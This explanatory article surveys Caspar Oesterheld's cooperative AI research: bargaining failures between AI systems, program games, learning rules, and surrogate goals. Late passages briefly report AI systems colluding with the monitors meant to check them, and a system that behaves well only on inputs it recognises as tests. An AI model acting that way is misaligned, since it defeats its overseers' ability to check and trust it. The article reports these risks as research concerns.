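# Caspar Oesterheld's case for cooperative AI as a safety priority

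## The argument that aligned AI systems could still end up in conflict

Cooperative AI is a branch of computer science that studies how AI systems acting for different people, companies or governments can work together and avoid damaging conflict. It takes most of its tools from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most AI safety research looks at one system at a time and focuses on alignment, meaning whether the system tries to carry out the wishes of its principal, the person or organization it acts for. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, argues that a serious danger would remain even if systems were aligned, because two systems could each serve their principals faithfully and still fail to reach an agreement, with results as bad as war.

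Oesterheld did much of this work as a PhD student of Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 fellowship profile, *Caspar Oesterheld*, lists him as assistant director of the university's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). He has since finished his doctorate. According to *Caspar Oesterheld*, a later profile from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, he now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on how well models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check. He has also mentored researchers for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to prevent extreme suffering and has written a lot about conflict between AI systems.

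### Two builders, two systems

Oesterheld laid out the case most fully in an October 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He described the central problem as one in which two parties each build an AI system, and the systems then meet in a mixed-motive game, an interaction in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Some of these interactions will matter little, but others could be catastrophic, and Oesterheld said existential risk is "most of my motivation" for the work. He was explaining why he chose the problem, not ranking it above others in AI safety.

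As an example, Oesterheld took an existing dispute between governments and supposed that AI makes some of the decisions. The example doesn't require a new weapon or a rogue AI. The United States and Russia disagree over Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin has raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons. Oesterheld thought their use there was fairly unlikely, and said it had seemed more plausible during the Cuban missile crisis.

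The game of Chicken shows the mechanism in miniature. Two players each choose to dare or to swerve. One can think of daring as sending troops into a disputed territory and of swerving as holding them back. Player A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Chicken has two equilibria in which nobody randomises: A dares while B swerves, and the reverse. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to daring and get 5 instead of 3. There is also an equilibrium in which both players leave the choice to chance. Let p be the probability that the opponent dares. Then the expected payoffs are:

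- Dare: −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p
- Swerve: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

A player randomises only if the two options are equally good, so 5 − 14p = 3 − 2p, which gives p = 1/6. Both players then dare at the same time in 1 game out of 36, and each gets 8/3 on average, a little less than the 3 they would get if both always swerved.

The outcome is much worse when the players do not share an equilibrium. Suppose A's system expects B's to swerve, and B's system expects the same of A's. From the formulas above, daring is the better choice whenever the other side's chance of daring is below 1/6, so each system will dare if it is more than five-sixths confident that the other will swerve. If both dare, a collision is certain. Each principal then gets −9, when any of the other three outcomes would have been better for both. Neither system disobeyed or misunderstood its principal. Each made the choice its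 principal would have wanted given its beliefs about the opponent, but the two systems' beliefs were incompatible.

This is a bargaining failure, in which the players' incompatible demands lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than some available agreement. The underlying problem is equilibrium selection, which means settling on one equilibrium when there are several and the players prefer different ones. Making war more destructive does not remove the problem. If a collision meant a loss of 97 instead of 9, players in the randomising equilibrium would dare only 1 time in 50 and collide 1 time in 2,500. But two systems that are each 99% sure the other will back down would still collide, and they would lose far more.

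Alignment can also fail to help when there is only one equilibrium. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower level. If they tie, they split the bonus. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 loses one point of quality but gains two points of bonus, so it gets 10. An agent can gain by undercutting the other in this way at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Humanity, which cares only about quality, then gets nothing, although each agent's payoff never differs from humanity's by more than 4. Adding more quality levels can make this difference arbitrarily small relative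 to the stakes, but the outcome is still the worst one. Game theorists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma.

### Could aligned AI solve the problem for us?

If we had very capable AI systems that did what we wanted, we could presumably ask them how to avoid conflict. Filan raised this objection and added that the AI would only have to do as well as human researchers would have done by trying. Oesterheld took the objection seriously and saw it as a problem for a lot of other research too. He thinks it is right about well-specified technical tasks. For example, he would expect human-level AI to be at least as good as people at designing an algorithm that finds good equilibria in three-player games.

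He gave two answers for the rest. The first is that the questions he works on are conceptual, so nobody can simply specify them to a machine and get the correct answer back. The second is that strategic skill doesn't always lead to good outcomes. In a bad Nash equilibrium, every player is already responding perfectly to the others, so training agents to respond better to their environment can produce extremely competent agents that are stuck in that equilibrium.

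The answer about conceptual questions looks weaker now than it did in 2023, partly because of Oesterheld's own later work. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) measure how well models handle questions where there is little evidence and one has to rely on argument. They list avoiding "catastrophic cooperation failures involving AI" among the skills worth improving in models. Their index combines tests of judging arguments, holding consistent beliefs, and solving decision problems that involve predictions or copies of the decision-maker. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and the realistic ceiling is about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. On the decision problems alone, Anthropic's Fable 5 got 98% right.

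Better conceptual reasoning in models would strengthen this objection, though Cooper and colleagues do not draw that inference. If models become good at the kind of question that Oesterheld said people could not hand over to them, then people can hand it over. His current research plan seems to lean this way. The outline of the research stream he mentors, MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, starts from the premise that AI will soon do most important work, and gives the aim as improving models at valuable tasks that ordinary training neglects. People would still have to help models get good at the right things in time, since that may not happen by default, but this is a different job from working out the theory themselves.

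Better reasoning does less to weaken the answer about bad equilibria. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written for CLR, Stefan Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would have had no guarantee of avoiding a crisis over Cuba. Suppose two AI systems notice that they use different standards for an acceptable deal. They could try to agree on one standard, but any standard will favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over which to use, and so on without end. Development may also have locked in a system's standards, or its beliefs about other agents, before the system was capable enough to reconsider them. Torges allows that reasonable agents might deliberate their way to a shared principle, but he sees no guarantee that training will select for such agents.

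The regress means that intelligence alone does not guarantee agreement, but it is less clear that the regress makes failure likely. Human negotiators face the same regress and still settle most of their disputes, often by stopping at some arbitrary but obvious point.

### Could the parties talk it out?

In real life people communicate, sign contracts and set up ways to enforce them, and Filan suggested that powerful AI systems would do the same. Oesterheld mostly agreed. He expects the parties to pay for a mechanism that makes an agreement binding if it only costs ten cents and there is one obviously good agreement. He found it odd that game theory has no great account of why talking works in such cases, given how easy it seems. This concession applies to the quality game above and arguably to Chicken too, at least with these payoffs, since the outcome where both players swerve treats them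 equally and an enforceable promise would secure it.

Oesterheld worries about the asymmetric case, where the players differ in what they have and what they want. Enforcement makes many agreements possible where there was only one equilibrium before, and here none of them stands out as the fair one.

Torges illustrates this with two friends who would rather go to a concert together than alone, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In his version, Stravinsky gives the larger total payoff and Bach the more equal split. Maximizing the total and splitting it equally are both reasonable standards, and a player who insists on one may meet a player who insists on the other. He then applies the problem to two powers bargaining over territory, where one makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and war follows if the other refuses. An agent that accepts any offer invites bad ones, so it has a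 reason to commit in advance to rejecting unfair offers. An AI system could learn such a commitment from its training environment or by imitating people.

Some evidence from humans suggests that standards of fairness depend on upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Torges cites findings that Western university students offer 42–48% on average, while mean offers across fifteen small-scale societies ran from 25% to 57%. In most cross-cultural studies, players cooperate less with people from other cultures than with people from their own. He treats this lower cooperation as only weak evidence for his view, because ordinary distrust of strangers would also explain it.

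Oesterheld thinks two other ways to avoid conflict don't work well either. One is for a player to commit first. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. But both players can try this at once, and each can also commit to ignoring the other's commitments. A race to commit also rewards deciding early, when players know least. He credits the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with this point. The other way is for one side to pay the other to drop the dispute. But then they have to agree on a price, and someone who believes you owe them $20 may turn down $5 and hold out for $18. In his work on safe Pareto improvements, Oesterheld tries to fill this gap by changing the game so that nobody ends up worse off than they would have in the original, however it would have gone.

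So negotiation can fail even between capable and honest parties, though these arguments don't show how often it would. Countries with very unequal interests do sign treaties, and a reader who thinks AI systems will negotiate at least as well as diplomats can accept all of these arguments and still consider the risk quite low.

### Does game theory describe real actors?

Filan also had several complaints about game theory itself. According to Daniel Ellsberg, the United States made little use of it in planning for nuclear war. It often predicts only that players will end up in one of many equilibria. Equilibria are hard to compute, so real players may never find them. The theory also deals badly with communication and with focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone for no strategic reason.

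Oesterheld accepted most of this. He said game theorists know about these problems and avoid some of them because they seem intractable. But he argues that AI changes what the theory is needed for. An economist predicting human behaviour can simply say that several outcomes are possible, while someone building a learning agent has to pick a training method, and with it some way of choosing among equilibria. He also thinks the model of a rational agent may fit future AI better than it fits people, who often act more cooperatively than it predicts. In the trust game, one player can give money, which is tripled, to another player, who can return some of it. Standard theory predicts that neither will give anything, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people generally give in both roles.

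In other respects he expects AI to have a harder time. Two Americans about to bump into each other on a pavement can both step to the right because they share a convention (Filan replied that this fails more often than one would think). Human conventions have also had a long time to compete, and the ones that worked have spread. AI systems that meet for the first time have no such shared history. One might answer that language models pick up human conventions from human writing, which would make them less like strangers than Oesterheld suggests. Either way, given the third objection, the case still depends on how trained systems behave, which only experiments can settle.

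### The research agenda and the 2025 report on multi-agent risks

The 2023 agenda starts with the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped about 9% very quickly and trading algorithms played a major part. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect such interactions between algorithms to become more common and have higher stakes. They review ways AI agents might come to cooperate, starting with ideas that also suit humans and ending with ones that seem far-fetched for anything except software. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures, two funders in this area, supported the work.

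The running example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. The classic remedy is repetition. If both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, a player who defects gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, cooperation holds as long as each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before it. But this remedy doesn't work for conflicts that happen only once, such as a nuclear war. Repetition also brings back the problem of equilibrium selection because, by the folk theorem, almost any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what they could secure when all the others punish them.

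Players could also disarm by taking turns giving up some of their possible moves, each checking that the other has done so before continuing. This cannot always reach a good outcome, and working out whether it can is computationally hard in general. A situation more specific to AI is playing against a copy of oneself. An agent might reason that its copy will make the same choice, and therefore cooperate, though philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound. Agents might also be able to read each other's code, which is the setting of Oesterheld's work on program games.

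An agent might not know whether it is real. In the trust game, for example, a second player who has just received $30 could be a simulation that the first player is running to see whether it would give anything back. If so, it should give something back, so that the real first player will trust the real second player. How much it should give back depends on how likely it thinks it is to be the simulation, and there is no settled way to calculate that. Conitzer and Oesterheld end with equilibrium selection, which they call understudied. It affects everything else on the list, because nearly all of these methods allow several equilibria without determining which one to play.

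Two years later, Oesterheld was one of 44 authors on a much broader survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025). The survey sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to work together among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example to keep prices high. The survey also describes seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Some agents know things that others do not. A small change in one part of a network of agents can alter how the whole group behaves. Training and competition can favour bad behaviour. Agents that keep adapting to one another can set off runaway feedback, as in a market crash. Agents may be unable to trust each other's promises, or may bind themselves to threats.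 A group can acquire goals or abilities that no member has. Systems made of many agents give attackers more ways in.

Oesterheld's concerns fall mainly under conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define broadly as any outcome of a mixed-motive game where another outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. He contributed to the chapters on conflict and collusion and co-led the one on commitment and trust, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. In that last chapter, commitment can help or harm, because an AI system that can bind itself can make credible threats as well as credible promises. The chapter's cautionary example is Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which made the threat of retaliation credible by making retaliation hard to stop. It would have guaranteed a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer give orders.

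The survey adds private information as a cause of failure, which Chicken leaves out. A negotiator who does not know how much the other side will accept has to weigh a better deal against a greater risk of refusal, and sometimes the demands will clash. Hammond and colleagues argue that more capable AI may not fix this by default, because the difficulty comes from the incentive to hide information, not a lack of ability. They also ran a small test closely resembling the problem of mismatched expectations. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another on Indian rules. Although each copy had learned its own rules correctly, the two blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

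### What CLR researchers add

Torges agrees with Oesterheld that alignment does not remove the risk of conflict, but thinks AI developers are better placed to deal with it than the systems they build. Developers know less about which arrangement would end up favouring them, so they have less to fight over, and they can see that a catastrophe would be bad for everyone. They could train their systems to be compatible, or agree to build a single joint system. In his simple model, however, coordination looks close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and in a close race developers may lock in incompatible choices before seeing what the other has done.

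CLR researchers also care about conflict because they focus on preventing suffering on a vast scale. Torges writes that the worst bargaining failures could lead to human extinction or something worse. Conflict could cause such suffering largely through threats. Anyone who wants leverage over an opponent has a reason to threaten whatever the opponent most wants to avoid, and may carry out the threat if bargaining fails. On this view, work on conflict could be worth doing even if alignment fails, for instance by keeping spite out of systems that humans no longer control. The CLR case is therefore broader than the one Oesterheld put to Filan, which rested on existential risk and on systems that do what their principals want.

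## What is proved about agents that can read each other's code

People can only guess how an opponent will decide, but a program might be able to find out by reading its opponent's code. Oesterheld studies this through program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it acts. In a second interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, he called these games a fairly literal model of some future dealings between AI systems. For example, a charity that lets an AI manage its donations could publish the code that makes the decisions. Governments and companies already work a little like this, since outsiders can read their constitutions and bylaws.

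His standard example is a simplified version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2023 agenda. Each player can either add 1 to their own payoff (defect) or add 3 to the other player's (cooperate). A player always gets 1 more by defecting, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose the players submit programs. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the program game. The idea dates from 1984, and by Oesterheld's count researchers have since reinvented it about three times.

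The programs cooperate only if both players submit exactly the same text. If one copy has an extra space, both defect. They also defect if one player writes "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". People who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but two companies that write complicated systems in different years probably won't write matching text.

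### Programs that look for proofs

One sturdier design searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. In the easiest version to follow, the program looks for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. Against a copy of itself, the proof is trivial because both halves of the statement describe the same program. An extra space in one copy's code makes no difference, since it doesn't change what the program does.

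The better-known version simply looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a copy, this looks like an endless loop, since each program has to know what the other will do before it can decide. Löb's theorem avoids the loop by showing that if a proof system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. (A consistent system cannot prove such statements for every P, because it cannot prove its own reliability.) Let P be "this program cooperates with its copy". The program cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent does, and its opponent is the same program, so the proof system can prove from the code that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem P is then provable, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. A player who switches to a defecting program gains nothing, because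 a sound proof system never proves that a defector cooperates.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement is provable, so a computer could not yet run this as described. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a fixed proof length. The two players' programs still cooperate if their limits are long enough, even if the limits differ.

The outcome depends heavily on which statement the program tries to prove. If the program instead looks for a proof of defection and otherwise cooperates, the same argument shows that it defects against its copy. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) collects surprises of this kind along with ten open problems, and argues that even the outcomes of single games in this setting are poorly understood.

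One of those problems was what happens when "defect unless there is a proof of cooperation" plays against "cooperate unless there is a proof of defection". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved it with a symmetry argument for the proof system they use. Exchanging the labels "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so the two must play opposite actions. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the second cooperates. A computer checked this proof in the language Lean. Language models wrote most of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean, which fits Oesterheld's expectation that AI will be good at well-specified technical problems.

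It is less clear how far these results apply to real AI systems, because nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do. Filan reads the proofs as a stand-in for good beliefs that agents have about each other, and Oesterheld agrees. On that reading, applying the results to real systems requires something like Löb's theorem to hold for beliefs that fall short of proof, and it may not.

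### Programs that run each other

Running a program is much easier than proving things about it. But if two programs each run the other to copy its move, they will call each other forever. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this by cooperating outright with some small probability e. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the other player, and copies the opponent's move.

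When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance e of being the last, so the process stops with probability 1. It takes (1 − e)/e nested runs on average, which is 99 when e is 1%. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that, so both players cooperate.

To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability p when it faces this one. This program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. The opponent gets 1 whenever it defects and 3 whenever this program cooperates, so its expected payoff is:

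(1 − p) + 3[e + (1 − e)p] = 1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)p

As long as e, the probability that the program cooperates unconditionally, is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, its own probability of cooperating. The opponent then does best by always cooperating, which gets it 3. With e at 1%, always defecting would get it 1.03. At exactly 2/3 the opponent is indifferent, which is still enough for an equilibrium. Above 2/3 the program cooperates unconditionally so often that the opponent does better by defecting.

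Oesterheld compared the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's earlier rounds take place only in simulation, so it also works for a conflict that happens once. Filan objected that the repeated simulation seemed wasteful when e is small. Oesterheld agreed, but thought a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the simulation.

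The two sturdier designs also cooperate with each other. The simulation program does whatever its opponent does, apart from a small chance of cooperating anyway, so a proof-based program can easily prove "if I cooperate, it cooperates". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that three proof-based programs and the simulation program all cooperate with one another in any pairing, given a mild condition on one of them. Players choosing among these four programs therefore do not have to agree on one in advance, at least in this game. The copy-checking program is not compatible with any of the four.

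"Sturdy" has no agreed formal meaning, and Oesterheld recalls a game theorist who found it strange that the field had never defined the property it was trying to achieve. The simulation program also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn more. He isn't sure this is a flaw, because other programs may be checking how it treats an opponent that looks naive. One of the proof-based programs in the 2022 note does exploit naive opponents. Before cooperating, it checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. He finds this kind of test a bit of a hack. Ideally, a program would check whether its own defection would make the opponent defect, but it is hard even to say what that means for a program with fixed code.

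### Three or more players

If three programs each simulate the other two, every run starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. When e is below 1/2, that is more than one, so the number of runs tends to grow and the simulations may never end.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program gets a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below e, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Since the simulated programs share a list, they all stop at the same number, and removing more numbers lets a program look further back than the opponent's last move. (The programs need to store results they have already computed, or the expected running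 time can be infinite.)

If all players can see the same random list, essentially the same folk theorem holds for these programs as for repeated games. However, the players must use the same source of randomness in the same way. The programs punish anyone who relies on private randomness, which is a drawback when a player needs it, for example to choose a password.

Without a shared list of random numbers, the theorem fails. Oesterheld explained why with a third player, Alice, who uses her private random numbers to defect some of the time. You simulate Alice with your random numbers and I simulate her with mine. Your simulation may show her defecting while mine shows everyone cooperating, and neither of us learns what she will do in the real game. If punishing her requires both of us to act at once, we will often fail.

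The paper illustrates this with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If only one pirate runs off with the loot, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a thief. Suppose Alice, the first pirate, runs off with probability 3/4. Each of the others detects this with probability at most 3/4, independently, so both hire lawyers at most 9 times in 16. Alice then averages 10.75, more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. The others can't deter her by running off as well, because the first two thieves in line both get 14, and she still averages about 10.66. If the others shared their random numbers, they could act together and hold her to 9.

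Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that get information about each other only by running each other cannot secure full cooperation among these pirates. The proof assumes a mild condition that rules out programs designed to loop forever. The limit does not apply to copy-checking programs, for which the full folk theorem holds, but those programs are brittle. It also does not apply to games where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as in Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld is fairly sure that a full folk theorem also holds for proof-based programs with shared randomness, but he knew of no paper that proves it.

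### The limits of reading code

Oesterheld has "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems. Game theorists often take them as good news because they mean that cooperation is possible, but they also mean that so many bad outcomes are possible. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can cooperate 60% of the time while the other always cooperates, which gives the first 3.4 on average and the second 1.8. The second player accepts this because the first player's program defects against any program that doesn't accept the split, and mutual defection would give the second player only 1. The first player could cooperate only slightly more than a third of the time, which would leave the second barely better off than under mutual defection.

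Transparency can make aggressive commitments credible, just as it does promises. If both players submit programs that cooperate only on the 60% split in their own favour, neither program's condition is met and both defect. The outcome is worse in Chicken, where two programs that dare unconditionally will collide even if they read each other's code perfectly. Having more equilibria also makes equilibrium selection harder. Oesterheld sees shared randomness as one mitigating factor, because it makes the equilibria form a continuous range, which leaves room for compromise.

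He also expects players will rarely show each other their full source code, if only to keep secrets. Less information might even help by leaving fewer equilibria to choose from. He has studied the case where agents see only how similar they are.

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency more generally by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces. They proved that partial transparency does not change the possible outcomes if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. For example, if one side tests the other's system on a set of inputs, and the system can tell those inputs from real ones, its owner can make it behave well on the tests and however they like elsewhere.

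Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with a Prisoner's Dilemma and a library of eight programs. With full transparency, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection were equilibria, but when they simulated populations in which higher-earning programs spread, every run ended in full cooperation. With partial transparency, more information generally led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where programs had little information. These results are mildly encouraging about equilibrium selection, but the game is symmetric and has one obviously good outcome, so it is the kind of case Oesterheld was already optimistic about. Each program could only cooperate or defect, so none could hold out for a 60% split. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation here as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might use what they know about one another to collude.

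### How should the program itself reason?

These theorems are about which program the person who writes the code, the principal, should submit. They don't address how the program should reason if it makes its own decisions and knows that others are predicting or running it. The copy-checking program just follows its code without weighing its payoffs. Oesterheld considers it an open question what the principal's point of view corresponds to from the agent's side, which is one reason his work on cooperation keeps returning to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally.

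The simplest case is an agent facing an exact copy of itself. Whether the agent should cooperate is disputed, but Oesterheld thinks it should. The usual objection is that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so defecting still raises its payoff by 1. The question is somewhat academic for humans, since even siblings aren't that similar, but running many copies of a program is routine.

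In his 2023 conversation with Filan, Oesterheld argued that regret minimisation, a common standard of rationality for learning agents, gives the wrong answer in cases like this. An agent chooses repeatedly among options, and its regret is how much better it would have done by always following the best of a fixed set of advisers. By this standard, a good learner's average regret per round should shrink to zero. If one of ten people advising you on chess is a grandmaster, you should end up playing at least as well as if you had always followed the grandmaster's advice.

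In his counterexample, whoever fills two boxes can work out the agent's probability of taking the left one. Both boxes get $1 million for each percentage point of that probability, and the right box gets one extra dollar. An agent that always takes the left box gets $100 million each round, while one that always takes the right box gets $1. But regret is calculated with the contents of the boxes held fixed, so the agent has regret every time it takes the left box, because the right one held a dollar more. Its average regret approaches zero only if it learns to take the right box nearly always, which earns it about a dollar a round.

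The example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle about a being that predicts your choice and fills boxes accordingly. Some philosophers would defend taking the extra dollar because the money is already in the boxes when you choose. Oesterheld admits that the set-up is far-fetched, but being predicted by others is close to the core of game theory. Researchers sometimes justify Nash equilibrium by showing that regret minimisers who play each other reach something like it, if their behaviour settles at all. He thinks this justification is partly circular, because regret treats the other side's behaviour as fixed, which already assumes the idea behind Nash equilibrium.

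Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a different standard. An agent should test infinitely often every hypothesis it can efficiently compute, and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. One way to meet this standard is to hold an auction in each round. Every hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its virtual money. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the hypothesis receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, and those that promise too little are outbid by more accurate ones. The agent also has to give out some free money so that every hypothesis gets tested, which means it will occasionally follow terrible recommendations, though less and less often.

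This agent doesn't consider what it would have received from the other box. In the two-box problem, an agent that doesn't randomise takes the left box with probability either 0 or 1. A hypothesis that recommends the right box can therefore deliver only $1 when it wins, and it can't keep outbidding one that delivers $100 million. The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Hypotheses that recommend cooperation earn 3 whenever they win, because the copy cooperates too, while those that recommend defection earn only 1, so the agent learns to cooperate.

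The outcome is much less clear when the two agents are not quite identical. A hypothesis in one agent might base its advice on something that the other agent's hypotheses don't depend on, such as the colour of a spot on the wall. The first agent can then sometimes defect while the other cooperates, and cooperation breaks down. Under some assumptions Oesterheld and his co-authors get a folk theorem that allows cooperation, and under others the agents end up in a Nash equilibrium, which here means defection. In his own trial runs the agents generally learned to defect, but the hypotheses were fairly simple and none was aimed at coordinating with hypotheses in the other agent. In 2023 he was still unsure whether cooperation could arise without tuning the two agents to be near-exact copies.

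## What is proved about commitments that make conflict less costly

Binding commitments can make conflict worse by setting off a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by CLR in April 2026, gives an example with two AI systems. Each locks a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, neither can back down.

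One fix is an escape clause that makes an agent's demand lapse if the other side has already made an incompatible one, but an opponent who sees the clause can demand whatever it likes. An agent could also stop listening, so that nobody can expect to sway it by committing early. DiGiovanni points out in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that the opponent might do the same.

The need to agree on a price is one drawback of paying the other side to drop the dispute. Oesterheld also calls such a deal unsafe, because whether it helps both sides depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. Paying someone $10 to go away is worthwhile only if you would probably have lost more than $10 otherwise.

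### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld's alternative leaves the contest as it is and makes its worst outcome less harmful. He explained it to Filan with the example of an AI agent that manages your money. Someone thinks you owe them $20 and considers threatening to report your online bank account unless the agent pays. They have some case, so it isn't obvious who should give way. The worst result is that they make the threat, the agent refuses, and they carry it out. You lose the account, and they have wasted their time and still don't have the $20.

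Suppose that, before any threat is made, you open a dummy account you don't care about. In a way the other person can check, you tell your agent to value the dummy as much as you value the real account, and never to give in to threats against the real one. The other person will now threaten the dummy instead. Their prospects are the same as before, because the agent is as likely to pay to protect the dummy as it would have been to protect the real account. If it pays, you lose the same $20. If it refuses, they report the dummy, which your agent considers a disaster but which does you no harm.

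Protecting the dummy account is a surrogate goal, a goal you give an agent so that others aim their threats at something you don't care about. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post a year later, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

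The threatener must have no reason to prefer the real account as a target. If they doubt that the agent cares about the dummy, they may keep threatening the real account. DiGiovanni suggests making the scheme slightly favour the threatener. The agent would be as likely to give in to a threat against the dummy as to a threat against the real account that would cost a little more if carried out. The agent doesn't have to change all its values for this, only how it responds to threats.

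Filan said the plan amounts to deliberately misaligning your AI with your preferences, which could easily go wrong. Oesterheld agreed that real cases would be much more complicated. For instance, you might not know how much people would have to give up to make various threats. He would leave such details to the AI, perhaps by telling it to adopt whatever surrogate goal you would have wanted. That only works if the AI is already aligned well enough to follow such an instruction.

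### Flags instead of troops

Only one player has to act in the bank account example, but in other cases the players have to commit together. Suppose two countries dispute a piece of territory, and each lets a commission of experts decide whether to send in the army. Both governments could instead tell their commissions to choose between sending a person with a flag and sending nobody, and to treat a clash of flags as if it were as bad as war. The commissions would face the same dilemma as before and should resolve it in the same way. But if both send someone, two people with flags meet instead of two armies, and the countries might then split the territory.

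Neither government would adopt the flag rule alone, because troops beat a flag-bearer, so each has to bind itself on condition that the other does too. They could use the proof-based programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each side adopting the rule if it can prove that the other adopts it. A contract should not also require the best reply to the other commission's predicted decision. The other commission could then decide to send someone, which would make staying at home the best reply.

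Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). Players have representatives play a game for them, and can jointly tell the representatives to use only some of the actions and to value outcomes differently than the players do. Such instructions are a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if they are certain to leave every player at least as well off as the instruction "play the game as best you can" would.

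### The definition

The simplest version of the definition comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. To check whether a new game is an SPI on an old one:

1. In both games, remove every action that is strictly worse for a player than some other action, whatever the opponents do. Repeat until there are none left.
2. Match the remaining actions of the two games one to one, so that every old outcome has a new counterpart. For each player there must be a positive number m and a number b such that an old payoff of v always becomes mv + b.
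3. Check that every new outcome is at least as good for everyone as its old counterpart, and that at least one is better for someone.

Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles that player prefers. The two games therefore have the same equilibria and pose the same strategic problem.

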